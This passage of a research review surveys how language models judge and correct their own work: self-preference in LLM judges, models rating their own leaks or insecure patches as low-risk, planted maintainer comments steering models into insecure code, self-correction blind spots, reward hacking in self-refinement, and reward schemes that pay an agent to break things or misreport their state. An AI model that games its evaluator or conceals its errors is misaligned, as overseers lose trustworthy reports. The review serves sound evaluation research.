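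Mahbub and Feng then had each judge paraphrase its rival's answer, so that both answers were in the judge's style. They expected self-preference to fall further, but it rose. Without a difference in style, the judges apparently chose the answer that matched their own conclusion. Self-preference can therefore occur because a model makes the same error when judging as it did when answering, as well as because it is lenient.

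Style still affected the three stronger models, which became more likely to accept the rival's correct choice when Mahbub and Feng paired it with an explanation in the judge's own style.

### Preferences a model has earned

A strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) separated this earned preference from unearned preference by using mathematics problems, factual questions and programming tasks whose answers a program can check. Eleven judges compared their own answers with those of the same seven models. To measure both kinds of preference, Chen and colleagues counted only the pairs in which exactly one answer was correct.

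When strong models preferred their own answers, those answers were mostly correct. The largest Qwen2.5 model, with 72 billion parameters, was right 96.6 per cent of the time when it preferred its own mathematics answer. But when its own answer was wrong and the other was right, it still chose its own 86 per cent of the time in mathematics and 73 per cent on factual questions. Stronger models generally made fewer mistakes, but they were more likely to prefer their own answer when it was wrong.

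A strong model can have an excellent overall record as a judge and still miss most of its own mistakes, because it is rarely wrong. Suppose that exactly one answer is correct on each of 100 problems, and that the judge's own answer is correct on 95. If it chooses its own answer on all 95 of those problems and on four of the other five, 95 of those 99 choices are right, but it has missed four of its five mistakes.

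Those missed mistakes may not show favouritism. A judge that cannot solve a problem may mistake any wrong answer for a right one, whoever wrote it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this with a control. For each problem where the judge had answered worse than a rival model, they replaced only the judge's answer, using another model's answer that was also worse than the rival's. If the judge favours itself, it should choose its own bad answer over the rival's more often than it chooses the substitute.

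Roytburg and colleagues applied this control to four earlier experiments, including those of Panickssery, Chen and Mahbub, using 16 models and 37,448 comparisons. On average, it accounted for 89.6 per cent of the measured self-preference, and about half of the individual results lost statistical significance. The table gives some of their results. The middle column shows the average probability that the judge votes for its own answer when that answer is worse, and the last column shows how much higher this is than the probability for the substitute.

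| Judge and task | Votes for its own worse answer | Excess over the substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, mathematics | 54.1% | 20.0 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B, mathematics | 21.4% | −3.8 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B, factual questions | 62.0% | 19.3 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B, factual questions | 65.4% | 23.3 points |
| GPT-4, news summaries | 49.2% | −17.8 points |

With the control, GPT-4 graded its own worse summaries less leniently than those of other models. This is striking because much of the early evidence for self-preference came from news summaries. However, the result covers only 59 cases, and another model, GPT-5, decided which summaries were worse.

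Some of the larger models still favoured themselves. The excess for Qwen2.5-72B in mathematics comes from only 20 problems, but it was about as large on 50 factual questions. The substitute answer might have been wrong in a different way from the judge's, in which case shared error could still explain the excess. Roytburg and colleagues checked this by keeping only substitutes with the same wrong answer as the judge, and got similar results with more uncertainty. They conclude that self-preference exists but that earlier experiments greatly overstated it.

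Newer judges also favour their own work when the criteria are objective. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, asked twelve models whether work met specific criteria, such as passing a software test, and checked the verdicts with a program. When code failed a test, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to say it had passed when the code was its own as when it came from an unrelated model. On a set of simpler instructions, such as avoiding commas, eleven of the twelve judges favoured their own work, but the bias was statistically significant for only two.

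The twentyfold ratio is large partly because its denominator is small. GPT-5's verdicts on code were 97 per cent accurate overall, so it rarely passed other models' faulty code. The ratio also compares different faults. GPT-5's own code fails where GPT-5 has misunderstood something, and the same misunderstanding can affect its verdict. Pombal and colleagues report that self-preference persists when they control for difficulty and judge quality, but the ratio of 20 does not include Roytburg's control.

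Even a small bias can change a ranking. In a test of medical conversations, Pombal and colleagues found that self-preference shifted models' scores by up to 10 points. GPT-5 scored itself about 4 points higher than a panel of judges did.

### The same action in a different place

Khullar and colleagues measured self-attribution bias by showing models the same action in different parts of a conversation. Chat software divides a conversation into user turns and assistant turns, and the model treats the assistant turns as its own earlier output.

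In the baseline, the action appeared in a user turn at the start of a new conversation, and the model rated it. In the previous-turn format, the action appeared as the model's own earlier message, and the user then asked for a rating. In the same-turn format, the model produced the action and rated it in a single response.

SWE-bench is a collection of real software problems with tests for the solutions. Khullar and colleagues had models write patches, or small code changes, for these problems and rate how likely the patches were to be correct. They scored the ratings by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen faulty one, counting ties as half. A perfect judge scores 1 and random ratings score 0.5.

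When GPT-5 rated its own patches in a new conversation, its AUROC was 0.99, meaning that it misordered about 1 in 100 pairs of one working and one faulty patch. Its AUROC fell to 0.92 in the previous-turn format and 0.89 in the same-turn format, or about 8 and 11 misordered pairs in 100. Faulty patches became harder to tell from working ones because their ratings rose more. GPT-5 evidently had the knowledge to spot the faults, since it did so in the new conversation.

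Khullar and colleagues also tested whether models would approve unsafe code. They planted comments in software files that appeared to come from the project's maintainers and contained instructions to write insecure code. They kept only patches in which the model had followed these instructions, then asked it whether to approve the change. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve the unsafe patch when the conversation presented the patch as the model's own work.

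In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak of confidential documents 0 out of 10 for risk when it had just leaked them, but 9 or 10 when it rated the same leak in a new conversation. Large changes in the opposite direction were five to ten times rarer. An earlier paper, *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer*, reports that models rated clicking a phishing link as 20 per cent less risky after being made to click it.

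Each of the ten models showed the bias in at least some settings, though not all showed it in every setting. Telling a model that it had written a patch had little effect. In new conversations, average risk ratings usually stayed within half a point on a ten-point scale whether the prompt named the model itself, another model or no one as the author. In the label experiment by Panickssery and colleagues, by contrast, a label could reverse a judge's preference. Their judges were older models and had to choose between two texts, which may make a label matter more.

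A developer who tests a judge on ready-made examples could easily miss this bias. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches, its AUROC stayed at 0.99 even when the patches appeared in Claude's own turns. But when GPT-5 rated its own patches, it scored only 0.89 or 0.92. The bias still appeared with ready-made examples in some computer-use scenarios, where the models had not chosen the actions.

Readers of a forum post by Khullar and colleagues asked how much of the effect comes from the text appearing twice in the conversation and how much from the work that led up to it. Claude's steady ratings of GPT-5's patches suggest that the format alone is not enough to produce the effect. The experiments used short, simple tasks, so the size of the bias in an agent that works for hours is unknown.

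### Errors a model corrects only for others

Where an error appears also affects whether a model corrects it. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) placed the same error either in a user's message or at the start of the model's own response. In one example, the user asks for 1 + 1 and the inserted error is "The answer is 3." The model pointed out the mistake when it was in the user's message, but when it was in the model's own response, the model ended the response without correcting it.

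Tsui defines the self-correction blind spot as

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after its own error) / (accuracy after the user's error)

The blind spot is 0 if the model recovers equally well from its own errors and the user's, and 1 if it never recovers from an error in its own response. A model that reaches the right answer 36.3 per cent of the time after its own error and 55.6 per cent after the user's has a blind spot of about 0.35. Dividing the accuracy on its own errors by the accuracy on the user's helps distinguish failing to use knowledge from not having it.

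For errors that Tsui planted, the average blind spot was 64.5 per cent across 14 openly available models without special training in reasoning, and 41.4 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4, a more capable commercial model. Tsui also took errors that the models had made themselves and left uncorrected, and presented them as coming from the user. The models caught only 4.3 to 10.8 per cent of these. He treats this as a lower bound on the share they knew enough to catch, because a model may overlook an error it knows enough to fix even when the error appears to come from the user.

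The planted-error test changes both who appears to have made the error and where the model has to correct it. A model replies to a user's error in a fresh turn, but it has to interrupt its own response to correct an error there. Tsui notes that his design cannot separate the two effects, and he limits his claim to the position of the error in the conversation.

Tsui traces the blind spot to training data. People who write example responses for models usually supply polished answers without false starts. In several common collections of such examples, the typical response contains no words like "wait" or "however" that often introduce a correction. In two collections generated by reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, the typical response contains 30 such words in one and 170 in the other. Tsui fine-tuned a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on 5,306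 of these longer examples, and its blind spot shrank by 76 per cent. Most of the examples had nothing to do with mathematics, but the model still improved at correcting mathematical errors, so it had probably learned a habit of correction rather than new facts. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) has since proposed a mathematical model of the effect.

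### Removing the bias from a single judge

Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot Tsui measured by 89.3 per cent without any training. DeepSeek-V3, which has no special reasoning training, rose from 57 to 90 per cent accuracy, almost the same as its reasoning counterpart. However, every test item contained an error, so the results do not show how often the same prompt would make a model abandon a correct answer.

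Asking the judge to reason before its verdict has given mixed results. Chen and colleagues found that reasoning made judges less likely to favour their own wrong answers, and that models trained to reason at length did best. With the substitute-answer control, Roytburg and colleagues found no consistent benefit, and Qwen models often favoured themselves more after reasoning. Khullar and colleagues found that varying how much Claude Sonnet 4 reasoned when rating unsafe code didn't consistently reduce self-attribution bias. These findings can be consistent if reasoning mainly helps a judge solve the problem. The judge would then catch more wrong answers, whoever wrote them, and the control would remove most of the apparent reduction in favouritism.

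Another method changes the model's internal activity while it is judging. In *Breaking the Mirror*, Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) did this by adding a steering vector, a fixed set of numbers that shifts the activity in a chosen direction. This reduced unjustified self-preference by up to 97 per cent, much more than prompting or further training with DPO. But its effects were unstable when the judge was right to prefer its own answer, so it could replace one kind of error with another. Roytburg, who also worked on *Breaking the Mirror*, later warned with colleagues that such methods may be correcting the judge's general uncertainty rather than favouritism. Tsui used a similar technique to make two small models treat their own errors more like a user's, and they corrected more of them.

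Moving the work into a new conversation avoids self-attribution bias by definition, because the bias is measured against ratings given that way. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) proposes this for reviews in general and predicts that it will also avoid the blind spot, but does not measure the blind spot directly. Developers may still be tempted to ask for a rating in the same conversation because it is easier to set up and reuses earlier computation.

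Judging in a new conversation does not remove self-preference, since the judges in those experiments already saw their answers without the conversation that produced them. Changing a few words of an answer can further weaken a judge's ability to recognize it as its own. But Mahbub and Feng argue that disguising the answer cannot eliminate the preference, because a judge has to rely on its beliefs about what is correct, and those same beliefs may have produced the answer.

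## When a model can correct its own mistakes

Judging a program fairly does not fix it. To correct the invoice program, the agent has to notice that some invoices reach customers on the wrong day, trace the fault to the line that reads dates, and rewrite that line without breaking the rest. It can fail at any of these steps. It may overlook the problem, as happens with the blind spot for its own errors, or notice the problem but blame the wrong line. It may also find the right line but not know that British dates put the day first.

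A failed test shows a model that something is wrong, an error message often shows where, and a manual may show how to fix it. Researchers call revision without such outside help intrinsic self-correction, where the model has only its own answer and a request to review it. Much of the disagreement about self-correction comes from experiments that gave the model more help than was obvious.

### Repairs and damage

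Revision can also spoil a right answer. Let p be the share of answers that are right before revision, f the share of wrong answers that revision fixes, and b the share of right answers that it spoils. Accuracy afterwards is

p(1 − b) + (1 − p)f

Revision improves accuracy only if (1 − p)f is greater than pb, where p is the share of answers that are right at first, f is the share of wrong answers the model fixes, and b is the share of right answers it spoils. Suppose a model is right 80 per cent of the time, fixes 20 per cent of its wrong answers and spoils 6 per cent of its right ones. For every 100 answers, it fixes 4 and spoils 4.8, so its accuracy falls from 0.8 to 0.8 × 0.94 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.792.

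Self-correction raises a model's accuracy only if f/b > p/(1 − p), where p is its initial accuracy, f is the share of wrong answers it fixes and b is the share of right answers it spoils. At 80 per cent accuracy, f must be more than four times b, and at 95 per cent, more than nineteen times. A strong model should therefore leave most of its answers alone, which it can do only if it can tell which ones are wrong. If a perfect checker picks out the wrong answers, b is zero and every fix raises accuracy.

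### The dispute over self-correction

In *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), a model writes an answer, writes feedback on it, and rewrites the answer using that feedback, for up to four rounds. The procedure requires no training, and the paper reported that it improved scores by about 20 percentage points on average across seven tasks and three OpenAI models.

Revising its own work raised ChatGPT's score from 44 to 67 per cent on a task that required a sentence covering 20 to 30 given concepts. In mathematics, the three models gained between 0 and 0.2 points. ChatGPT's feedback on its mathematics answers was "everything looks good" in 94 per cent of cases, although a quarter of the answers were wrong, so it must have missed at least three quarters of its errors. The models' gain in mathematics grew to more than 5 points when an outside source told them which answers were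 wrong.

The 20-point average also combines different kinds of score. For example, GPT-4's score for writing dialogue rose from 25.4 to 74.6 per cent. These figures are the shares of comparisons that the original and revised replies won, so they add up to 100. Judges preferred the revised reply about three times out of four, which is a clear improvement but not the same as getting 49 more answers right in every 100.

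*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested intrinsic self-correction on questions with definite answers. Each model answered a question, then twice reviewed its answer and answered again. GPT-4's accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell from 95.5 to 91.5 and then 89.0 per cent. The accuracy of Llama 2, with 70 billion parameters, fell from 62.0 to 36.5 per cent. When GPT-3.5 changed a mathematics answer, it was more likely to replace a right answer with a wrong one than to fix a wrong one.

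GPT-4 answered only 200 mathematics questions, so its drop in accuracy amounts to 13 answers. The wording of the prompt also mattered. GPT-4 Turbo lost only half a point in mathematics when asked to verify its answer and explain, but none of the prompts that Huang and colleagues tried produced a gain.

Huang and colleagues traced earlier successes to outside help. Some researchers had used the correct answer to decide when the model should stop revising. This sets b to zero, because the model never revises a right answer. When Huang and colleagues did the same, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 75.9 to 84.3 per cent in mathematics. On a multiple-choice test it rose from 75.8 to 89.7 per cent, but there, telling the model that its answer is wrong also eliminates one of the options.

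In Self-Refine's sentence-writing task, the feedback prompt described the requirements more fully than the original prompt did. When Huang and colleagues put the full requirements in the original prompt, the model scored 81.8 per cent on its first attempt. Revision lowered the score to 75.1 per cent.

Improvements from extra computation can also be mistaken for self-correction. In one popular method, several copies of a model debate an answer. When each method used nine responses per question, accuracy in mathematics was 83.0 per cent for debate and 88.2 per cent for a plain majority vote.

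The two papers agree more than their titles suggest. Both found no benefit in mathematics when a model reviewed its own work without outside help, and most of Self-Refine's gains came from tasks such as dialogue and code readability, which Huang and colleagues did not test. A model can detect a dull reply or a missing word more easily than an error in a tidy-looking calculation.

The survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024) reached a similar conclusion. It found no earlier work showing successful correction from a prompted model's own feedback on general tasks. Correction did work with reliable external feedback, after large-scale fine-tuning, or on tasks exceptionally well suited to it. Other work that year defended the opposite view, including *Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024).

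### Learning to correct during training

Reasoning models often check and restart their work within a single long answer, so asking them separately to check it may turn up few further mistakes. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *ScRPO*, tried this with two small models trained on the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Unlike the older models, neither became less accurate on average across five sets of mathematics problems, but the model with 1.5 billion parameters improved only from 58.8 to 59.2 per cent, and the one with 7 billion stayed at 74.6 per cent.

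Training had a larger effect. Li and colleagues collected a model's wrong answers during ordinary reinforcement learning. At intervals they returned these to the model, told it each solution was wrong, and asked for an analysis and a corrected solution. If the new answer was right, the reward reinforced the analysis. The larger model went from correcting about 15 per cent of its past errors to a peak of 32 per cent.

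Average accuracy on the five problem sets rose by 6.0 points for the smaller model and 3.2 for the larger one. Ordinary reinforcement learning alone gave 3.7 and 1.8 points, so the correction stage added only 2.3 and 1.4. In that stage, the model was always told that the solution was wrong, so it did not have to detect errors or learn to leave correct answers alone.

In *S2R*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained models to notice errors as well. In each response, the model alternates between attempting the problem and checking its attempt, until a check finds no mistake. They fine-tuned the models on such sequences, including the models' own failed attempts, and then used reinforcement learning with known answers. In one version, each check received a reward of 1 if it was correct and −1 if it was not, so approving a wrong answer was penalized.

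Training on about 3,100 of these sequences raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on 500 competition problems from 51.0 to 81.6 per cent. Training the same model on an equal amount of ordinary long reasoning from a larger model raised its score to 80.2 per cent. Most of the improvement may therefore come from learning to reason at length rather than from learning to correct mistakes.

Both methods reward correct answers or accurate checks. Rewarding improvement between attempts would be riskier, because a model could increase its reward by making its first attempt worse.

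The finding of Huang and colleagues still largely holds when models are only prompted, but these results show that training can teach a model to revise its mathematics without help. The training itself still depends on outside help, because known answers determine which corrections the model learns. Li and Ma worked with models of at most 8 billion parameters, so their results don't establish how much the largest current models gain from another round of review.

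### Recognising a right answer

A model can benefit from checking its work without repairing anything. It can write several answers and discard those it judges wrong. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured this benefit as the generation-verification gap, the accuracy of the answers after the model's own judgement has filtered them minus their accuracy before. In Zhou's notation (a for accuracy, T and F for the shares of right and wrong answers accepted), this is

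gap = aT / (aT + (1 − a)F) − a

A model that discards the answers it judges wrong becomes more accurate only if it accepts a larger share of its right answers than of its wrong ones. Suppose 60 per cent of its answers are right, and it accepts 90 per cent of the right ones and 50 per cent of the wrong ones. Of every 100 answers, it keeps 54 right and 20 wrong, so accuracy among the kept answers rises to 73 per cent. If it accepted 90 per cent of both kinds, accuracy would stay at 60 per cent.

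Song and colleagues sampled 128 answers to each question from models without further training for conversation, and had each model judge its own answers. Most small models gained nothing in mathematics. Only the largest models benefited on four-by-four Sudoku puzzles, where the researchers had expected large gains because a finished grid is easier to check than to fill in. Qwen2-72B's score rose from 8.8 to 25.8 per cent, while the 7-billion-parameter version did not improve. Checking a Sudoku still takes some reasoning, and the smaller models had probably seen many worked checks of mathematics in training but few of Sudoku.

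The gap also shrinks when a model trains on the answers it has kept. In mathematics it fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for small and large models. The models also became less likely to produce any right answer in a large batch of samples, perhaps because their filtering had removed rare correct answers.

On trivia questions the gap was below 1 percentage point at every model size. Song and colleagues had predicted this, reasoning that a model can't state or recognise a fact it hasn't learned. But in *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught eight openly available models invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and found that the models learned to confirm a fact before they could state it. When training moved on to unrelated facts, the models' ability to state the old ones collapsed faster than their ability to confirm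 them.

Davidson and colleagues found the same pattern in the GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 families with basketball scores and share prices from 2002 to 2024. For some older events, which the web covers less fully, the models could recognise the right figure but could not produce it.

These findings are compatible because the two experiments supplied the answers differently. Davidson and colleagues gave the models a correct answer and a false one to judge, while Song's models judged only answers they had produced themselves. A model can't use its ability to recognise the right name if that name never appears among its samples, and the wrong names that do appear are ones it already finds plausible. Such a model may gain more from checking candidates from a search engine than from checking its own guesses.

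Models can also keep accepting old errors when they check answers. When Davidson and colleagues replaced the models' answer to a question with a new one, the models stopped giving the old answer but still confirmed it as correct. A model that checks an outdated document could therefore approve a statement it would no longer make.

### Higher scores without better essays

If a model revises its work to satisfy its own evaluation, the score can improve more than the work does. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024), one language model wrote and revised essays and, with a different prompt, scored them and gave feedback. People scored the essays by the same criteria. Over repeated revisions, the model's scores rose without a matching rise in the human ratings. No training took place, so the feedback within the conversation was enough to steer the essays towards what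 the evaluator rewarded.

In Zhou's later coding experiment, a model chose the best of its own sixteen programs, which similarly widened the gap between judged and true quality. Song and colleagues saw a milder version of this effect when models compared their own answers in pairs and passed the winners to the next round. Each round generally improved accuracy less than the one before. The wrong answers that survive several rounds are those the judge is worst at detecting, so further judging by the same model removes fewer of them.

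Drift of this kind could also have inflated Self-Refine's results, since Madaan and colleagues used GPT-4 to judge some comparisons. But they also had people compare outputs blind, and GPT-4's preferences correlated fairly well with the human ones, at 68 to 82 per cent depending on the task. Their procedure stopped after at most four rounds, which limits how far the answers could adapt to the evaluator.

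### Agents that revise themselves after a failure

Some agents respond to a failure by changing their own instructions or code. Such a repair affects every later task, including tasks the agent already does well. In *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?*, Rong He (2026) asked whether these repairs fix the failures that prompted them and whether they help on new questions.

The study began with public records of the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system in which coding agents rewrite agent code and benchmark scores help determine which versions are developed further. The system usually picks one of an agent's failures at random and shows it to a model that proposes a change. If the proposed change depends on the failure shown, the new version should fix that failure more often than the agent's other failures. The new version fixed the failure shown in 12 of 145 cases, compared with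 the 16.4 expected if the choice of failure made no difference.

In the main run on software problems, a typical edit fixed about 7 of 58 tasks and broke about 6. The best agent still scored 50 per cent. In a simulation where edits neither helped nor harmed on average, the median best score was 51 per cent, because the system could keep building on versions that happened to score well. Selection alone could therefore explain the progress, although the simulation doesn't show that it did.

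In controlled experiments with clearer feedback, Qwen3-4B answered 180 reasoning questions by following a short written playbook, then saw one of its failures with the correct answer and rewrote the playbook. The revisions corrected the failure the model had seen 52 per cent of the time, compared with 27 per cent for its other failures. But overall they corrected 28 per cent of the 37 wrong answers and made 31 per cent of the 143 right ones wrong, so accuracy fell by 19 percentage points.

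More than half of the spoiled answers failed because of their length or format. Many revisions had changed the line that kept answers short and set their format, so the agent reached the length limit or wrote the answer in a format the scoring program did not accept. A longer limit and more lenient scoring reduced the loss to about 10 points.

The results improved when the original playbook contained planted errors, such as a rule to round arithmetic results to the nearest ten. Revisions then fixed 25 per cent of 84 wrong answers and spoiled 11 per cent of 96 right ones, a net gain of 5.4 points. But the agent often misidentified the cause of its mistakes. Another planted rule was to write counts as words, so the agent answered "five" where the scoring program required "5". In 6 of 12 such cases, the agent diagnosed the mistake as a failure to follow the rule. None of the 12 revisions fixed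 the problem, and two worded the faulty rule more firmly.

A second experiment tested the revised agents on 240 questions not used in the revisions, and prevented the agent from changing the answer format. Qwen3-4B now changed only 5 to 7 per cent of its right answers to wrong ones. When the playbook contained a planted rule, one revision raised the model's accuracy on the new questions by 2.2 to 4.4 points. Eight rounds, with a separate set of questions to screen out harmful revisions, raised it by 14.5 points. Without a planted rule, one revision slightly lowered accuracy, and eight rounds changed it by only 0.4 points.

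Repair also worked on errors that had not been planted. An agent that answered questions about a shop's database made systematic mistakes, such as comparing dollars with cents. Edits confined to one component raised its accuracy on new questions by 9.8 points. But that component was chosen using knowledge of the correct code, so this result mostly measures how well the agent repairs a fault that has already been located for it.

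The gains on new questions were concentrated where many failures shared an identifiable cause that the agent could change. This does not establish that the shared cause produced the gains, because the agents with planted errors also started with lower accuracy and had more room to improve. The lack of improvement elsewhere does not prove there was nothing to fix. The controlled experiments used two small models, and the records of self-modifying agents came from a single system.

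In *Don't Forget What You Just Learned*, Kansal, Ullrich and colleagues (2026) reported more lasting gains from a method called Self-Direction. After a failure, the agent reviews its attempt, writes up to 24 short examples of better behaviour, and uses them to train an adapter, a small set of extra parameters that leaves the original model unchanged. The agent then tries again with the adapter and stores it for similar tasks. On 165 research and assistant tasks, success rose from 38.8 to 55.8 per cent. The unchanged agent gained 10.9 of those 17 points when it was given three attempts at each task and a success in any of them counted.

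To see whether the repairs lasted, Kansal and colleagues reran 185 previously failed tasks three times each, allowing up to two attempts per run. The agent with stored lessons succeeded all three times on about 35 of these tasks, compared with 18 for an agent that simply retried. The lessons also carried over to harder tasks, as adapters from 28 easy tasks raised success on 86 harder ones from 40.7 to 51.2 per cent.

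Self-Direction avoids most of the damage seen in the playbook experiment because it starts each task with the unchanged model and loads an adapter only after a failure, whereas a rewritten playbook affects every question. In the accounting above, b stays at zero as long as the method identifies failures correctly. Restricting when adapters load matters because loading the wrong one made performance worse than the unchanged model's.

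The method still needs something to flag the failure. Kansal and colleagues say a grader, a user or the agent's own evaluation could do this, and their main experiments used the benchmarks' graders. If an agent had to detect its own failures, it would never load a lesson for a failure it mistook for a success.

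## Rewards for repair that make damage pay

An agent rewarded for each repair may get more reward by causing the damage first, like Russell and Norvig's vacuum cleaner that brings in its own dirt. A machine with only two states is enough to show when causing damage increases the agent's total reward and which rewards prevent this.

### When breaking a machine pays

This example is illustrative, and its numbers don't come from a published study. A machine is either working or broken. At each step the agent can leave it alone, break it without penalty, or repair it if it is broken. A repair earns a reward of 1, minus 0.2 for parts and effort, for a net gain of 0.8. The discount factor γ is 0.9.

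Suppose the agent breaks the machine and repairs it in turn, forever. Let W be the total discounted reward starting from a working machine, and B the total starting from a broken one. Breaking the machine earns nothing and leads to a broken machine one step later, while repairing it earns 0.8 and leads to a working one:

W = 0.9B

B = 0.8 + 0.9W

Putting the second equation into the first gives W = 0.72 + 0.81W, so W = 0.72/0.19, or about 3.79.

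An honest agent waits for the machine to fail by itself, which happens with a probability of 10 per cent at each step, and then repairs it. The equation for B stays the same, but now

W = 0.9(0.9W + 0.1B)

This gives W = 0.072/0.109, or about 0.66. Breaking the machine is worth almost six times as much to the agent, and the principal's machine is then broken on half of the steps instead of one in eleven.

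A cost for breaking the machine would weaken the incentive. Let d be this cost, r the net gain from a repair, and p the probability of a natural fault. Comparing the two strategies shows that damage pays when

d < γr(1 − p)/(1 + γp)

The threshold in the example is 0.59, and it falls to 0.34 if γ is 0.5. A principal could try to impose the cost as a fine, but it rarely sees who broke the machine. If it catches one deliberate breakage in ten, the fine has to exceed 5.9, more than seven times what the agent gains from a repair.

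### The bicycle that rode in circles

Reinforcement learning agents have found such loops by trial and error. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. An agent rewarded only at the goal may take a very long time to reach it, so they also rewarded theirs for riding towards the goal, but in their first experiments they did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, and collected the reward on the part of each circle that led towards the goal.

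Riding away corresponds to breaking the machine, and riding back to repairing it. Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), give a numerical example. Every move subtracts 1 from the reward, reaching the goal adds 100, and there is no discounting. If each move in the right direction also earns a bonus of 3, a step forward gains 2 and a step back loses 1. The agent therefore gains 1 each time it goes forward and back, and after enough repetitions the total exceeds the reward for reaching the goal.

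In *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues reproduced the effect on a 20-by-20 grid with the goal in the far corner. Their agent earned a bonus for every move right or down, the two directions that lead to the goal. Over 50 runs of 100 attempts each, it got worse at reaching the goal as training went on, because it had learned to loop back and earn the bonus again.

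### Rewarding the machine's condition

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a form of added reward that an agent cannot collect by going in circles. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is usually higher for better states. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives the added reward

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

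This method is called potential-based shaping. In the example, suppose the potential is 1 when the machine works and 0 when it is broken, and F replaces the reward of 1 for a repair.

| Change in one step | Added reward F |
|---|---|
| Working to broken | 0.9 × 0 − 1 = −1 |
| Broken to working | 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9 |
| Stays working | 0.9 × 1 − 1 = −0.1 |
| Stays broken | 0 |

Leaving a working machine alone gives a reward of −0.1 at every step, for a discounted total of −0.1/(1 − 0.9) = −1. Breaking it gives −1 and fixing it a step later gives 0.9, which comes to −0.19 per cycle after discounting. Each cycle counts 0.81 times as much as the one before, so the total is −0.19/(1 − 0.81), again −1. Since the added rewards have the same total under both strategies, the better choice depends on the penalty for repairs. A penalty of 0.2 at every second step lowers the value of breaking and fixing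 to about −1.95, so the agent does better to leave the machine alone.

The two totals match because the added rewards cancel along any path. Starting from state s₀, they sum to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

Every potential after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, at the same discount, so the two cancel. After n steps only γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀) is left. Discounting shrinks the first term towards zero, so the sum approaches −Φ(s₀) whatever the agent does.

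Ng and colleagues proved from this that potential-based shaping leaves the set of best strategies unchanged. Klassen notes that it also lowers the value of every strategy by the same amount, so a nearly optimal strategy stays nearly optimal. Without discounting, the proof also requires that the task be certain to end whatever the agent does and that the final state have a potential of 0, since otherwise the leftover term does not vanish. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that a designer who knows nothing more about the task cannot rely on any other form of added reward, because it may change which strategy is best.

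Because of the same guarantee, shaping cannot create a reason to repair the machine. Once F has replaced the repair reward, an agent with a broken machine gets 0 by doing nothing and −0.2 by fixing it and then leaving it alone. The principal still has to reward what it wants, for example by giving a reward of 0.1 for each step that starts with a working machine. The table compares this per-step reward with the original scheme and leaves out shaping, which would subtract 1 from every figure in the last column.

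| Strategy, starting from a working machine | Reward of 1 per repair | Reward of 0.1 per working step |
|---|---|---|
| Break and fix in turn | 3.79 | −0.42 |
| Wait for faults and fix them | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| Never fix | 0 | 0.53 |

Rewarding working time is enough to make honest upkeep the best strategy, so the only reason to add shaping is to speed up learning. With shaping, a repair earns 0.9 at once instead of small rewards spread over many later steps. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that for several common algorithms such shaping has the same effect as using the potentials as the learner's initial value estimates. The speedup varies. When Harutyunyan and colleagues converted the bonus for moving right or down into an extended potential-based form, their agent learned much faster than one without the bonus. *Benchmarking Potential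 Based Rewards* reports only marginal speed gains for a humanoid robot, though the potential-based rewards were less sensitive to their scale.

### Who measures the condition

The shaping rule deducts 1 for any fault, whether natural or deliberate, so the principal does not need to find out who broke the machine. But someone has to measure the state truthfully at every step.

Suppose a new record starts with each repair job, as in a garage. The record shows a broken machine being fixed but never a working machine being broken, so the agent receives 0.9 for each repair and avoids the deduction of 1. Breaking and fixing the machine is then worth 3.32, nearly as much as under the original scheme.

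False reports are just as damaging. If the principal gives a reward of 0.1 for each step at which the agent says the machine works, the agent can say so forever and never repair anything, which is worth 1, compared with 0.75 for honest upkeep. Shaping based on the same reports does not help, since it subtracts 1 in both cases. Rewarding the machine's condition removes the gain from damage only if the measurement is an external anchor.

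### Rewarding a better second answer

A language model that earns a reward for improving on its first answer has a similar reason to get that answer wrong.

Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, used a reward of this kind to train two of Google's Gemini models. In their method, SCoRe, the model answers a problem, reads an instruction saying that there might be an error in its solution, and answers again. The instruction is the same whether the answer was right or wrong. During training, a program checks both attempts against the correct answer or a set of tests. Let r₁ and r₂ be 1 for a right attempt and 0 for a wrong one. The first attempt earns r₁, and the second earns

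r₂ + α(r₂ − r₁)

Here α controls the size of the bonus for improvement, and Kumar and colleagues set it to 10. The table leaves out a separate penalty for drifting from the original model.

| First attempt, then second | Reward for the first | Reward for the second |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, wrong | 0 | 0 |
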